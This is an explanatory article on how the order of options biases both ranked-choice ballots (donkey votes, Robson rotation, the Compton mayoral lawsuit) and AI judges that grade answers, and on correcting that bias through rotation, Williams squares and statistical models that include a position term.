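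Before the November 2022 elections, Atsusaka surveyed 258 people in Oakland, California, about its mayoral race and 354 people in Alaska about its races for the US House and Senate. Each respondent saw the candidates in a random order. Individual positions had little effect on how respondents ranked candidates or whether they chose them. Of 264 estimated effects, 24 were statistically significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance, and they showed almost no consistent pattern.

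Four candidates can be ranked in 24 ways, so a ballot can have 24 possible shapes. If the candidate order is random and everyone ranks by preference, each shape should appear on about 4.2% of ballots, however popular the candidates are, because the same preferences produce a different shape under each order. In the Alaska surveys, some shapes were far more common than others, especially the diagonal.

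Respondents also ranked the same candidates twice, usually in different orders. In the House race, 31% drew the same shape both times, although only 3% had seen the same order twice. In the Senate race, the figures were 37% and 1.6%.

Donkey votes seem to be much less common in real elections. Alaska rotates the order of names across its 40 state House districts, so Atsusaka could compare how often voters gave a particular ranking in districts where it matched the printed order and in districts where it did not. Among Senate ballots that ranked all four candidates, the difference was between 0.6 and about 3 percentage points. These estimates are rough because the rotation starts from alphabetical order instead of a random draw, and because the comparison assumes that voters in the two sets of districts had similar preferences.

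Atsusaka concludes that pattern ranking may affect results even when the order is fully randomized. This can happen, but probably only in very close races. A voter who draws a diagonal on a randomly ordered ballot casts a random ranking, which is as likely to help one candidate as another. If 5,000 people did this, their votes would split almost evenly between the last two candidates left in the count, typically leaving one ahead by about 70 votes. Pattern ranking may do more harm in surveys, because random rankings pull every candidate's average rank toward the middle and make real differences in support look smaller.

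### A judge that grades a batch

AI judges sometimes grade many items in one prompt, which avoids repeating the instructions. Each grade may then depend on the grades before it. Li and Ding had Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches, each in a new random order. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those right after an acceptance.

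To separate this effect from the quality of the proposals, Li and Ding fitted a model of each judge's decisions. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and higher values mean a better one. In its simplest form, the model is

log-odds of acceptance = θ + β × (previous item accepted) + γ × (first in the batch) + u

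θ is the item's quality as the judge sees it, and u is how lenient the judge is in that batch. Each term in parentheses is 1 if true and 0 if false. For Gemini, β and γ are both about −0.53, so accepting one proposal multiplies the odds of accepting the next by about 0.59. All three judges had a negative β. The versions for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude also include the decisions two and three items back.

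Claude's first-place effect was large and positive, with a γ of 1.88 and a β of −1.06. In the simplest form of the model, with those values, Claude would accept the first of six equally good items 91% of the time, the second 42%, and the rest between 51% and 54%.

The fitted models also predicted new data well. Li and Ding collected 100 more batches and measured how often each judge made particular sequences of decisions, such as a rejection and then an acceptance. Of these 36 measurements, 34 fell within the models' 95% prediction intervals.

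Despite these order effects, averaging over many random orders is a good way to find the best item. Each item appears in every slot about equally often and follows a similar mix of other items. A better item is more likely to be accepted in any given context, so the best one should have the highest acceptance rate.

The conditions differ slightly because an item can never follow itself. Li and Ding therefore prove the result only for cases where the top two items' acceptance rates are far enough apart. With 30 items and Gemini's β, a gap of about 2.3 percentage points is enough. The required gap shrinks as the batch grows.

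Li and Ding also tested Williams squares, which place every item in each slot equally often and directly after every other item equally often. They simulated batches of six items, one slightly better than the rest, and counted how often the best item had the highest acceptance rate. With Claude's settings, Williams squares raised this from 46.7% to 47.9% with 6 batches and from 48.1% to 51.2% with 18. With Gemini's settings, where the first slot differs little from the others, the squares made no detectable difference. The benefit shrinks in longer batches because most of the unevenness is in the first slot.

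### Comparing two groups

Average acceptance rates can mislead when we compare the quality of two groups of items, such as the outputs of two models. Suppose Group A has one item with log-odds of −3 and one with log-odds of +1, so the judge accepts them 5% and 73% of the time. Group B has two items with log-odds of −1, so the judge accepts each 27% of the time. Both groups have a mean quality of −1, but Group A's average acceptance rate is 39% and Group B's is 27%.

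This example has no order effect. The difference arises because acceptance rates cannot go below zero. The weak item in Group A starts with a low rate that can fall only a little, while the strong item's rate rises a lot. If most items were accepted more than half the time, the bias would reverse, because rates cannot go above 100% either.

For two groups with the same mean quality μ and similarly shaped distributions, Li and Ding show that the difference in average acceptance rates is approximately

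½ × π″(μ) × (s²_A − s²_B)

The function π gives an item's acceptance rate at each level of quality, averaged over orders. Its curvature at the mean is π″(μ), and s² is the variance of quality within each group. Order effects can change the curvature, but the curve would bend even without them. The expression does not depend on the number of batches, so collecting more data makes the difference look more certain but does not make it smaller.

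Li and Ding simulated two groups of 15 items with equal mean quality, where quality varied much more in Group A. A test at the 5% level should find a difference in 5% of simulations. A test on the average acceptance rates found a difference in 18.1% of simulations with 30 batches and 54.9% with 150. The table shows how often each method put Group A ahead, which should happen about half the time.

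| Batches | Average acceptance rate, random orders | Average acceptance rate, Williams squares | Fitted model, random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 83.1% | 82.7% | 43.7% |
| 90 | 95.1% | 94.6% | 47.6% |
| 150 | 98.1% | 98.5% | 48.5% |

Williams squares did not help, because the bias does not come from the order. Fitting the model and comparing the groups' average θ helped. With a standard test, this method found a false difference in 3.8% to 5.5% of simulations. A test that repeatedly resampled the batches was less reliable with little data, and found a false difference in 18.2% of simulations with 30 batches.

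The average acceptance rate is the right measure if a developer wants to know which model's outputs the judge accepts more often, and by that measure Group A is ahead. Group A's lead is a false positive only if the developer wants to compare mean quality in log-odds. Two groups with equal means in log-odds may have different means on another scale, so the developer needs a reason to choose log-odds.

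Li and Ding also applied both methods to real data. The three judges saw 30 pairs of statistical terms in 160 random orders and decided whether each pair was meaningfully related. A newer statistical method had found 15 of the pairs, and an older one had found the other 15. Human evaluation had favored the newer method in the 2020 paper that introduced it, which had Li as lead author.

With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the newer method did better in both the average acceptance rate and the fitted model. With Claude, the acceptance rates differed by only 0.7 points, which could be chance, but the newer method did clearly better in the fitted model. With Gemini, the newer method's acceptance rate was a statistically significant 3.8 points lower, but the fitted model showed no clear difference.

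Gemini accepted fewer of the newer method's pairs, so its average correctly describes its verdicts, although Li and Ding count the average as wrong because it contradicts the human evaluation. The 160 batches also provided less information for fitting the model than one might expect, because Gemini gave the same verdict every time on 60% of the pairs. Identical verdicts cannot show how far above or below the others a pair's θ should be, so the estimates for those pairs depend partly on an assumption that Li and Ding added to keep θ finite.

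## What rotation and balanced orders correct

With rotation, officials or developers don't have to rely on random draws to even out. Rotation cancels any advantage that depends only on an option's position, but it can leave an advantage that depends on which other options come before it.

### Rotation across precincts and districts

American officials who rotate names often change the order from one area to the next. In the 1970s, St. Joseph County, Indiana, began listing candidates alphabetically in the first precinct, then moving the top name to the bottom in each later precinct. California rotates by Assembly district.

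Everyone in a precinct or district sees the same order, so the result is fair only if the areas that list each candidate first are alike. It hardly matters if some candidates are listed first in one more area than others. With seven candidates and California's 80 districts, three candidates come first in 12 districts and four come first in 11. If being listed first adds 3 percentage points to a candidate's share in a district, the extra district adds about 0.04 points to their statewide share.

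Differences between the areas can matter more. Suppose the net order effect in a two-candidate race is 6 points, and the precincts that list X first cast 55% of the votes. X then gains 0.3 points overall. Or suppose the two halves of a city cast equal numbers of votes, but the order effect is 8 points in the half that lists X first and 4 points in the other. X gains 4 points in the first half and loses 2 in the second, for a net gain of 1 point citywide. With many small precincts, such differences usually nearly cancel.

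### Robson rotation

Tasmania, an Australian state, avoids most of this problem by mixing the orders within each polling place, so that consecutive ballot papers list the names differently. Its parliament changed the law in 1979 at the urging of a member, Neil Robson, and the method is known as Robson rotation. The Australian Capital Territory (ACT) adopted it for its 1995 election.

In both places, voters number the candidates in order of preference, and each district elects several members. The ballot paper lists each party's candidates in a column. When officials exclude the candidate with the fewest votes, they transfer each of that candidate's ballot papers to the voter's next remaining choice. Some voters choose a party and then number its column straight down. Australian officials call this a linear vote, and it is a donkey vote within a single column.

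Hawkey (2008), in *A discussion paper on Robson rotation in Tasmania*, gives the original orders for five names: ABCDE, BDAEC, CAEBD, DEBCA and ECDAB. Each name appears once in each place, so the candidates share the linear votes equally in the count of first preferences. But B is at the top of only one version, and D is second on it, so if B is eliminated, every linear vote for B goes to D.

Elections ACT's *The 1998 ACT Legislative Assembly Election* confirms that this happened in real counts. The commission sampled 5% of ballot papers and found that 25.2% were linear votes in 1995 and 22.6% in 1998. Linear votes affected the transfer of preferences every time officials excluded a candidate in 1998. According to Hawkey, the commission concluded that these votes had helped two members win seats that year.

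If a party has 10,000 ballot papers and 22.6% of them are linear votes spread evenly over the five versions, each candidate starts with 452 linear votes. When B drops out, D has 904 and the other three still have 452 each. If A and B are instead the last two candidates and all the ballot papers are still in the count, A has 1,356 linear votes and B has 904, because A is above B on three of the five versions. The original orders give every pair of names a three-to-two split.

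The simplest improvement is to print a second version of each order, with the same name at the top and the rest reversed. BDAEC, for example, would be paired with BCEAD. C and D would then get 226 linear votes each when B drops out, and the final two candidates, whoever they were, would have 1,130 each. The ACT's Assembly rejected this idea in 1997 because A and E would still get nothing from B.

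The commission then proposed 20 versions for a column of five, so that each candidate would be listed first four times, with a different candidate second each time. If B were the first to be eliminated, B's linear votes would split evenly among the other four. But if A had already been eliminated, B's linear votes on the version that listed B first and A second would all pass to whoever was third.

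The ACT Legislative Assembly's *2001 Week 6 Hansard (13 June)* records the opposition leader, Jon Stanhope, supporting bills to remove this "so-called glitch". The ACT moved to 60 versions of the ballot paper for columns of five candidates and 420 for columns of seven. In the set of 60, every possible ordering of the first three names appears once, so linear votes split evenly down to the third preference. Elections ACT's *Ballot papers* says the territory still prints 60 versions for each of its electorates, which now all elect five members.

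Using every possible order would take 120 versions of the ballot for five names and 5,040 for seven. Hawkey warned that thousands of versions would take longer to check and make printing errors more likely. Elections ACT pointed out that even a complete set would leave some luck in the result, because chance decides which versions reach the people who cast linear votes.

Tasmania had less reason to change. In two districts at its 2006 House of Assembly election, 8.3% of the major parties' ballot papers were linear votes. In a 2007 election for the upper house, which lists all candidates in one column, 1.1% of voters numbered straight down and 0.8% straight up. Several of the nine responses in the Tasmanian Electoral Commission's *Robson rotation discussion paper* supported doubling the versions for the House of Assembly, though Robson saw little advantage in any change. Tasmania now prints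 twice as many orders as there are names in a House of Assembly column, according to *Proportional Representation*, a guide from the Electoral Council of Australia and New Zealand. Local councils still use one order per name.

Some apparent donkey votes reflect a deliberate first choice. Hawkey found that strong candidates in Tasmania received up to three times as many linear votes as weak ones, although rotation put both at the top equally often. Presumably, some voters found their favorite at the top and numbered the rest of the column without much thought. Rotation does not and should not equalize those first preferences.

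### Swapping two answers

An AI judge comparing two answers can see them in only two orders, so judging the pair again with the answers swapped covers both. The developer still has to decide what to do when the two verdicts disagree. Averaging them gives each answer half a win, as a tie would. A stricter rule discards the pair.

The imaginary Judge 1 flips on 40 of 100 pairs. Averaging gives X a win rate of 60%. Dropping the flipped pairs leaves 60, of which X wins 40, or 67%. Both rules put X ahead whenever X has more consistent wins than Y, so they always agree on which of two models did better on the same pairs.

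The rules can disagree when a developer ranks several models. Suppose two models each face the same opponent on 100 questions:

| | Wins in both orders | Losses in both orders | Flips | Win rate, averaged | Win rate, surviving verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60% | 67% |
| Model N | 62 | 38 | 0 | 62% | 62% |

N is ahead under averaging, but M is ahead among the surviving verdicts. M's higher figure leaves out the 40 questions on which the judge did not pick a consistent winner. Judges tend to flip on close pairs, so the surviving verdicts come mostly from questions with a clear winner. Averaging is better for measuring an overall win rate because it keeps every question, but each flip pulls the result toward 50% and makes the comparison less sensitive.

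Surviving verdicts are more useful when the developer needs a reliable answer about each pair. If a judge with no position bias picks the better answer 90% of the time, and its errors are independent from run to run, two runs agree on the better answer 81% of the time and on the worse one 1% of the time. About 99% of the surviving verdicts are then correct. The gain disappears if the judge makes the same mistake in both orders. Few verdicts may also survive, as happened with Claude-Haiku-4.5 in the *BayesJudge* experiment.

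### What rotation leaves with three or more options

Rotating three answers gives the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, so each answer appears in each position once. But A comes before B in two of the three orders, B comes before C in two, and C comes before A in two.

This imbalance matters if the effect of coming first depends on the other answer. Suppose A takes 3 points from B when A comes first, because B then seems repetitive, and loses 3 points to B when B comes first, and that order has no other effect. Averaged over the three rotations, A gains (3 + 3 − 3)/3 = 1 point, whereas over all possible orders it would gain nothing. Adding the reversed orders, CBA, ACB and BAC, removes the error because A then comes before B exactly half the time.

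Drawing the starting order at random makes this error tend to cancel over many questions, but not within each one.

Simple rotation cannot balance the effect of voters who start at their favorite candidate, number down the column, and go back to the top to finish. Hawkey calls these circular votes and found them on 5.2% of the ballot papers in the House of Assembly sample and 2.4% in two local council elections. For a column of three names, the Tasmanian Government's *Electoral Regulations 2025* (2025) prescribe exactly the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. A circular voter who starts at A ranks the candidates A, B, C on all three, so B always gets the second preference. If the orders were reversed, C would always get it.

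Simple rotation becomes less balanced as the list grows. Two names next to each other in the starting order keep the same relative order in every rotation except one. In a ten-candidate statewide race in California, one of these names would be above the other in 72 of the 80 districts. If some voters like both candidates equally, choose whichever they see first, and are spread evenly across the districts, the upper name would get 90% of their votes. The random alphabet decides which candidate has this advantage, and rotation does little to reduce it.

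A Williams square fixes this for four items without adding any orders. One example is:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Order 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Order 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Order 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each item fills each slot once and directly follows every other item once. Order 3 is order 1 backwards, and order 4 is order 2 backwards, so each item comes before every other item in exactly two of the four orders.

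Tasmania's regulations come close to this for four names, using the orders ABCD, DCAB, BADC and CDBA. In any pair of names, each is above the other in two of the four orders. But A and B are adjacent in all four, as are C and D, while every other pair is adjacent in only one. Voters who compare neighboring names would therefore compare A with B far more often than A with C.

A Williams square would not have solved the ACT's problem. It puts B at the top of only one order, so all of B's linear votes would still go to the next name, C. Sharing those votes among all the remaining candidates takes more versions of the ballot. An AI judge that picks one winner doesn't need the extra versions for this purpose, because it has no later preferences to transfer.

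With an odd number of items, balancing both slots and pairs takes at least twice as many orders as items. The number of orders must be a multiple of the number of items so that each item fills each slot equally often. It must also be even so that each item in a pair comes first equally often. Five items therefore need at least ten orders, which Tasmania gets by doubling its original five.

### How much Williams orders add

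Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *Rotation Is Not Enough*, measured how much position bias remains after rotation. They gave seven open-weight models multiple-choice questions and had five of the models judge which of four answers was best. On 500 judging tasks, they ran all 24 orders of the answers and recorded the probability that the judge assigned to each answer.

The average over all 24 orders, m, is the target. It is the best available description of the judge's preference with the effect of order averaged out. Let p be the judge's probabilities under a single order, and let a be their average over a set of four orders. The share of order variance left by the set is

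average of |a − m|² ÷ average of |p − m|²

Here |a − m|² is the sum of the squared differences across the four answers, and the averages cover every possible starting order. A single order leaves 100%, and four different orders drawn at random leave 21.7%. The table compares rotation with Williams orders. Both methods also take four runs.

| Judge | Order variance left, rotation | Order variance left, Williams | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, rotation | Accuracy, Williams |
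|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10.3% | 4.9% | 83.9% | 86.8% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 10.2% | 7.7% | 82.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0% | 3.3% | 49.1% | 61.9% | 62.0% |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | 10.8% | 5.6% | 55.1% | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 8.7% | 5.0% | 42.8% | 51.6% | 52.6% |

Rotation removed 89% to 94% of the variance, and Williams orders removed more for every judge. Most of the improvement in accuracy also came from using several orders instead of one. Rotation added between 2 and 13 percentage points over a single order, and Williams orders added at most about one point over rotation.

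Reversing orders without balancing the slots worked less well. When Yuan and Yuan drew two random orders and added the reverse of each, more variance remained than under rotation for all five judges. For Qwen3.8-27B, 16.2% remained. Slots evidently mattered more to these judges than the imbalance rotation leaves in which option of a pair comes first. With six options in the multiple-choice test, however, the random reversed pairs did slightly better than rotation for two of the seven models.

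On six-option questions, Williams orders left 61% less squared error than rotation for Qwen3.8-27B and 40% less for Gemma-4-31B. The absolute reductions were small, at 0.0050 and 0.0083. This is like reducing the probability that a typical error shifts from one option to another from 6 percentage points to 4 for Qwen3.8-27B, and from 10 points to 8 for Gemma-4-31B.

These small shifts still changed some answers. Yuan and Yuan repeated each procedure from several random starting orders and checked how often the averaged result picked a different option. This happened 4.3 to 7.8 percentage points less often with Williams orders than with rotation, and all seven models improved. For Qwen3.8-27B, the rate fell from 14.2% with rotation to 9.7% with Williams orders.

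Greater stability did not reliably make the answers more accurate. Across the seven models, accuracy on the six-option questions was 0.69 points higher with Williams orders than with rotation. That gain missed the significance threshold Yuan and Yuan had set in advance, and no single model clearly improved. In a separate analysis of the judging tasks where order could change the winner, Qwen3.8-27B became more stable and 3 points more accurate. Llama-3.1-8B changed its winner less often, 19.7% of the time instead of 23.5%, but its accuracy stayed almost the same.

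Yuan and Yuan registered eight tests before the final runs, and five failed. The failures included the test of accuracy and a test of whether the imbalance between pairs explains why rotation can do worse than random reversed pairs on Qwen3.8-27B. The other three tested predictions from small trial samples, including whether measurements made with one judging prompt would carry over to another.

Three tests passed. The most important confirmed that Williams orders bring the two strongest models closer to their all-order average on six-option questions. The other two also tested predictions from trial samples. They are weaker evidence than they seem, because simple rules of thumb did about as well in both. In one of them, all 13 predictions about which set of orders would do better were correct, but the method declined to predict in 71 other cases.

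The main reason to use Williams orders is therefore that they require no more runs than rotation when the number of answers is even. A developer who already runs four rotations can run these four orders instead and get a somewhat more stable result. Williams squares also helped only a little in Li and Ding's simulations. A developer who runs only one order would gain much more by adding any balanced set.

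### Why a rotation audit misses what rotation leaves

Developers also use rotation to check whether a judge is sensitive to order, by seeing how much its verdicts disagree across rotations. This check cannot detect the errors that remain after averaging over the same rotations.

An extreme judge might pick A in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, and B in the orders CBA, BAC and ACB. An audit that used only the rotations of ABC would record three votes for A and miss the effect of order. Averaging over those rotations would not correct the bias either, because A would get 100% of the votes, whereas A and B would each get half over all six orders.

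The same relation holds for less extreme judges. If the starting order is random, then on average

total order variance = disagreement within the set + error left in the set's average

When Qwen3.8-27B judges four answers, rotation leaves 10.3% of the variance, so an audit that uses rotations detects the other 89.7%. An audit that uses Williams orders detects 95.1%. Yuan and Yuan advise against certifying a judge as robust to order based on rotations alone.

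For many purposes, though, the choice of orders makes little difference to an audit, such as when a developer only wants to know whether the winner ever changes. Among the tasks on which Qwen3.8-27B's winner changed under at least one of the 24 orders, four rotations revealed a change in 73.5% and four Williams orders in 73.8%. Each audit missed about a quarter of these tasks, and finding most of those would require running more orders.

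### Balancing the options in a scoring rubric

An AI judge can show position bias even when it grades one answer at a time. Some prompts include a rubric that describes each score from 1 to 5, and the judge chooses the description that fits best. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* treats this as a multiple-choice question and tests whether the order of the descriptions affects the score.

The experiment used six open-weight judges and four datasets, two of which had human ratings. Each judge scored every text under ten orders of the rubric: the five rotations of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the five rotations of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Every score appeared twice in each slot, so a judge with no position bias would choose each slot about 20% of the time. On a dataset of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last slot 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first slot, choosing it 27.8%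 of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B chose the five slots nearly equally often.

To test whether balancing improved the scores, the researchers compared three procedures with ten runs each: the balanced orders, ten random orders, and the usual order repeated ten times. They measured agreement with people by the correlation between the judge's average scores and the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

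Balancing helped mainly where the bias was strong. GPT-OSS-20B's correlation with people was about 0.08 higher with balanced orders than with the usual order on both datasets. GPT-OSS-120B, which had little bias, gained about 0.02. Each of the two Qwen judges gained clearly only on the dataset where its bias was stronger. Across the six judges and two datasets, balanced orders did detectably better than the usual order in 8 of 12 comparisons and never detectably worse.

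Removing a bias does not always improve the correlation with human ratings. If a judge's preference for the last slot raises every score by the same amount, the scores are too high but the correlation is unchanged. Order lowers the correlation only when it affects some texts more than others. Averaging over different orders reduces those uneven errors.

Exactly balanced orders added little over random ones. The correlations for the two could not be distinguished in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Among the judges that improved, using three orders gave about two-thirds of the gain from using ten, and using five gave about 85%.

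Small changes in scores can still matter when a developer uses the scores to select an answer. Changing the order of the rubric changed which of several answers scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts, even where the overall correlation with people's ratings stayed similar. When one prompt asked for several ratings, such as coherence and relevance, the order of those criteria also affected the scores. Rotating the score descriptions does not balance the order of the criteria, which need to be rotated separately.

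### Models designed to ignore order

Another approach is to change the model so that the order of the options cannot affect its answer. A method called PINE alters the attention step so that the model handles the options as an unordered set. If this works perfectly, one run is enough. But the altered model's answer may differ from the average of the original model's answers across different orders.

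Yuan and Yuan tested their own variant of PINE, which worked with only three of their seven models. On six-option questions, it lowered accuracy relative to the unmodified model with a single order, from 69.8% to 63.4% for Gemma-4-31B, from 38.9% to 31.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 39.2% to 35.8% for Olmo-3-7B. When the models judged four answers, it raised accuracy by 2 points for Gemma-4-31B and 4 for Olmo-3-7B but lowered it by 3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Averaging the unmodified model over four rotations was more accurate in all three cases.

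The variant did not fully remove order effects either. The order of fixed blocks of text did not affect its answers, but moving an option also changed its letter, and the letters did affect them. On the six-option questions, its answer differed for 32% to 60% of pairs of starting orders, depending on the model. A typical response also took 1.9 to 3.8 times as long as running six Williams orders together as a batch. These drawbacks apply to this variant and may be smaller for other order-invariant designs.

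## What statistical adjustment corrects

Statistical adjustment keeps the order of the options and corrects the result afterwards. This is common with AI evaluators but not with votes. In 2002, a California judge adjusted an election result this way, and an appeals court reversed the decision.

### Why officials don't adjust vote totals

In June 2001, Eric Perrodin beat Omar Bradley, the mayor of Compton, California, by 5,472 votes to 5,191. Perrodin's name came first on every ballot. Bradley sued, arguing that the city clerk had used the wrong random alphabet. Jon Krosnick, who co-wrote the Ohio study, testified that Perrodin had gained at least 306 votes by coming first (Grabmeier, 2002, *Ohio State Research May Help Change Outcome Of California Election*). The judge moved 306 votes from Perrodin to Bradley and declared Bradley the winner. In a city council race, the judge also moved 295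 votes from Leslie Irving to Melanie Andrews, which turned Andrews's 551-vote defeat into a 39-vote victory.

Both corrections relied on an average from other elections. Ortega (2003), in *Bradley v. Perrodin*, puts the average gain in Krosnick's Ohio races at 3.32%, and Grabmeier at 2.33%. The choice of average matters because Perrodin had only 51.3% of the vote. If Bradley's name had come first, Bradley would have won with any net order effect above 1.3 points. If the ballots had rotated the two names evenly, Bradley would have needed an effect above 2.6 points to win.

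If the effect is 3.32 points, Bradley therefore wins on either ballot. If it is 2.33 points, or the 1.5 points that Firoozi and Carney found in California's local races, Bradley wins only if listed first. If it is −0.1 points, their estimate for mayoral races, Perrodin wins either way. Compton's returns can't be used to tell which figure is right, because every voter there saw Perrodin's name first.

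The appeals court rejected both corrections on legal grounds. In the mayor's race, it found that the clerk had used the right alphabet. In the council race, the clerk should have listed Andrews first. But Ortega wrote that state law lets a judge discard only illegal votes, and that a vote for the top name is legal even if the voter knows nothing about the candidates. Moving 295 such votes would disenfranchise the people who cast them. Irving lost the seat anyway, for offenses that included illegally registering noncitizens.

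A flat correction would also be wrong for many individual candidates. In *How Much is Enough?*, Alvarez, Sinclair and Hasen (2005) estimated the effects of being listed first or last for each party's candidate in California's 1998 race for lieutenant governor. The Democrat gained 2.6 points from being first and 2.2 from being last, compared with a place in the middle. The Libertarian lost a little in either position. Some of this variation may reflect geography, because everyone in an Assembly district saw the same order. Alvarez and colleagues concluded that courts should not reallocate votes. Alvarez and Hasen had worked for the city of Compton in the lawsuit, but other studies also support the claim that effects differ between candidates and races.

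### Adding position to a model of quality

A developer can rerun an AI judge with the answers swapped to estimate its position bias on the same prompt and answers that the correction will apply to.

Most adjustments start from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a score. The chance that i beats j depends only on the difference between their scores:

chance that i beats j = σ(s_i − s_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

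The difference between two competitors' scores is the log-odds that the higher-scoring one wins. Equal scores give each a 50% chance. A lead of 0.5 raises the stronger competitor's chance to 62%, a lead of 1 to 73%, and a lead of 2 to 88%.

Davidson and Beaver's 1977 extension lets the order shift those odds. For an AI judge, it can take this form:

log-odds that the first answer wins = γ × (s_first − s_second) + β

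Here γ is the judge's sensitivity and β is its position effect. If two answers are equally good, only β remains, and the first-slot preference D is tanh(β/2). (*BayesJudge* puts β on a scale half as large, so its conversion is tanh(β).)

If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and β is about 2.2. If one answer is better, and its advantage in quality (γ times the score difference) is 0.5, a judge with no position bias would pick it 62% of the time. This judge picks it 94% of the time when it comes first (log-odds of 2.7) and 15% of the time when it comes second (log-odds of −1.7).

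Half the sum of the two log-odds is 0.5, which recovers the 62%, and half the difference is 2.2, which is the position effect. *BayesJudge* proves that judging the pair in only one order gives just the total of the quality and position effects, which many combinations of the two could produce.

### What averaging leaves behind

Swap-and-average instead averages the same two results, 94% and 15%, to get 55%. Neither slot has an advantage any longer, and the better answer still leads, but its lead over 50% has shrunk from 12 points to 5.

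Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, show why. Position bias pushes a judge toward near-certain choices, where a difference in quality changes its choice less often. Near an even choice, a small quality advantage raises the chance of winning by 0.25 times its size. At 90% or 10%, it raises that chance by only 0.09 times its size. The ratio is 0.36, which is 1 − 0.8². In general, if an answer's quality advantage is x and the developer averages both orders, its win rate is

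m(x) = ½ × [σ(γx + β) + σ(γx − β)]

At x = 0, the log-odds of m(x) rise with slope γ(1 − D²). When quality is nearly equal, averaging therefore removes the tilt toward a slot but lowers the judge's apparent sensitivity to 1 − D² times its true value. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimated sensitivity is also too low for larger quality gaps, though the exact factor depends on the size of the gap.

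A smaller lead takes more comparisons to detect. The next table shows how many comparisons a developer needs to tell two nearly equal models apart, relative to the number needed with a judge that has no position bias. These figures assume that the quality gap is the same on every question and that verdicts are otherwise independent. Judging one pair in both orders counts as two comparisons.

| Picks the first of two equal answers | D | Sensitivity left after averaging | Comparisons needed, random order | Comparisons needed, both orders or a position term |
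|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 96% | 1.1 times | 1.0 times |
| 75% | 0.5 | 75% | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 0.8 | 36% | 7.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 97.5% | 0.95 | 10% | 105 times | 10 times |

With random orders and a simple win rate, the number of comparisons needed grows as 1/(1 − D²)². In the example above, where the gap is a little larger, the developer needs seven to eight times as many. Much of that increase comes from random variation in which answer is shown first. Judging both orders cancels this variation, and a position term accounts for it, so either one reduces the growth to about 1/(1 − D²). Neither removes the rest, because each verdict carries little information about quality when the judge usually chooses by position.

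A position term adds almost nothing to swap-and-average when a developer uses a single judge with balanced orders and only wants to know which model is better. It matters more when the developer wants to know how much better it is, when the orders are unbalanced, or when the developer has to compare and combine several judges.

Unbalanced orders make the loss of sensitivity worse. Liu and colleagues work out a case in which the true sensitivity and β are both 1. With balanced orders, a model without a position term would estimate a sensitivity of about 0.79. If the better answer comes first in only 40% of comparisons, the estimate falls to 0.53. With the position term included, the estimate is 1 in both cases.

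### Tests on real judges

Some ranking methods estimate how sensitive each judge is to quality and give more weight to the judges that seem most sensitive. A developer might also drop the least sensitive judges. If the method ignores position, a judge that strongly prefers one slot can appear unable to recognize quality.

Liu and colleagues tested for this with 65,208 published judgments from four datasets. In the largest, In-House, 18 judges compared 45 models on 990 questions. The researchers estimated position effects and model scores on 594 questions, then estimated each judge's sensitivity on another 198, with and without the position effect. Three judges gave a zero or undefined ratio. Sensitivity was higher with position included for 14 of the other 15. Llama-4-Scout strongly favored the second slot, and its sensitivity rose from 0.36 to 0.67. Most judges had a weaker slot preference,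 and their sensitivity changed much less.

The ratio between the two estimates followed 1 − D² closely, with a correlation of 0.99 on a log scale. If the quality gaps are small and the orders are balanced, the algebra of the two fits makes the ratio about 1 − D², whatever verdicts the judge gave. The match therefore shows that real data come close enough to those conditions, but not that the higher estimate is the judge's true sensitivity.

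A better test is whether the adjusted model predicts verdicts on new questions. The table compares the models by log loss, which measures how badly the predicted probabilities fit the actual verdicts. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time scores 0.69. The last column shows how many of the three least sensitive judges no longer rank in that group once the model includes position.

| Dataset | Judges | Log loss without position | Log loss with position | Reduction | Judges leaving the bottom three |
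|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-House | 18 | 0.623 | 0.482 | 23% | 1 |
| UltraFeedback | 20 | 0.609 | 0.505 | 17% | 1 |
| MT-Bench | 20 | 0.521 | 0.437 | 16% | 2 |
| Chatbot Arena | 10 | 0.615 | 0.529 | 14% | 0 |

Position clearly matters for predicting verdicts. The full model also includes terms for answer length and for whether an answer came from the judge's own model family, but these added a clear improvement only on Chatbot Arena, where log loss fell by another 0.007. Lower log loss doesn't prove that the ranking of the answerers has improved, because a model can predict verdicts better simply by learning that a judge usually picks the first slot.

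A developer who dropped the three least sensitive judges on UltraFeedback would drop Mixtral-8x7B if the statistical model left out position. Including position raises its estimated sensitivity from 0.01 to 0.60 and moves it from 19th to 15th of 20. Dropping it based on the first estimate would therefore be a mistake, although it still ranks low.

On MT-Bench, adding a position term to the statistical model moved GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of claude-v1. The order of all six models then matched a ranking based on 1,689 human votes on the same answers. The adjusted scores also predicted those votes slightly better, with a log loss of 0.560 instead of 0.569. This is the most direct evidence that adjustment can improve a ranking, but it comes from two neighboring models swapping places on one benchmark.

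Liu and colleagues also ran simulations with a known ranking. Five judges compared eight AI models, and the wordier answer was shown first 85% of the time. With 10,000 judgments, the full statistical model identified the best AI model in 96 of 100 runs, compared with 12 for a statistical model that adjusted only for length. Without any bias terms, intervals meant to contain the true win probability 95% of the time did so 55% of the time with 1,000 judgments and 36% with 10,000, because more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

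The full model's intervals contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time when they accounted for how verdicts on the same question tend to agree, but only about 83% of the time when they treated every verdict as independent. These results are a best case, because the researchers fitted the same equations they had used to simulate the judges.

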